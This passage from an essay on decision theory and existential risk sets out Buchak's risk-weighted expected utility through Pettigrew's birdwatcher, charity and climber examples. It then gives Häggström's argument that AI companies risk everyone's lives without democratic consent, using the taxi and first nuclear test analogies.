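The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility lies between expected value and maximin. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with the example of a birdwatcher, Sheila. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to choose the certain 49.

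Buchak's theory allows this by giving more weight to worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In Pettigrew's main example, the weight is the probability raised to the power 1.5. A 50% chance gets a weight of 0.35, so the second reserve is worth only 35 species to Sheila.

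The same weighting would matter to the forecaster who gives a very good outcome 0.7 and a very bad one 0.1. Her chance of avoiding the very bad outcome is 0.9, which gets a weight of 0.9^1.5, or 0.854, leaving 0.146 for the very bad outcome. The very good outcome gets 0.7^1.5, or 0.586, so her odds of 7 to 1 count as only 4 to 1. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths it involves and γ is 2, Jones's break-even odds for wealth with longer lives are 4.6 to 1. She would then accept the gamble by expected value but refuse it by Buchak's rule.

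Caution of this kind doesn't always favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew compares donating to a charity that works for a long, happy future with donating to one that works for a painless end to humanity. In his example, a billion years of extraordinary happiness have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a billion years of misery, exactly as bad as the happy future is good, have a probability of 1 in 10 million. The happy future is a hundred times more likely, so expected value favours the first charity. But with the 1.5 weighting, the happy future gets only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one, so the theory recommends the second charity.

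Many people will take this as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong, and Pettigrew doesn't say what to conclude. The result is also fragile, because the same weighting would favour the first charity again if the happy future were more than about 2.5 times as good as the miserable one is bad, perhaps because of its art and science. But the example shows that a cautious person has to decide which outcome is worst. If they fear that AI would let a small group enslave everybody else for good, they have an extra reason not to build it, but if they expect a miserable future without AI, they may have a reason to take the risk.

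People also differ in how cautious they are. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together on a mountain. Five would risk a dangerous stretch to reach the summit, and three would turn back. If the leader falls, everyone falls, and she has no time to ask them. He thinks she should turn back. When we don't know someone's attitude to risk, Buchak would choose for them as if they were as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Pettigrew finds this too strict, since a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people think them too dangerous. He would give extra weight to cautious people without letting them veto the decision.

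### Who agreed to the gamble?

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, the AI companies haven't asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

People have risked everyone's lives in this way before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. Physicists now know that it couldn't have ignited the atmosphere, but Häggström's point is that the people in charge did not know that then.

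He asks for democratic consent rather than informed consent from every person, like the consent a patient gives before an operation. Giving everyone a veto would stop almost all large engineering projects, including the kinds that have made people richer, but anyone without a veto would face the risk without having agreed to it. Democratic consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks neither condition holds at present.

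Expected value doesn't account for whether people consented to a risk, which is a serious objection to deciding by it alone. A 5% risk that voters have accepted and a 5% risk that a company has imposed on them involve the same number of expected deaths, but the second is also unjust. The objection holds even without an exact estimate, as long as the risk is too large to ignore.

Democratic consent would still be hard to get. People in other countries and future generations can't vote in an American election, though both would bear the loss. A decision to wait also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as an 80-year-old who may die before the cures arrive. Voters would also want to know how large the risk was before accepting it, so somebody would still have to estimate it.
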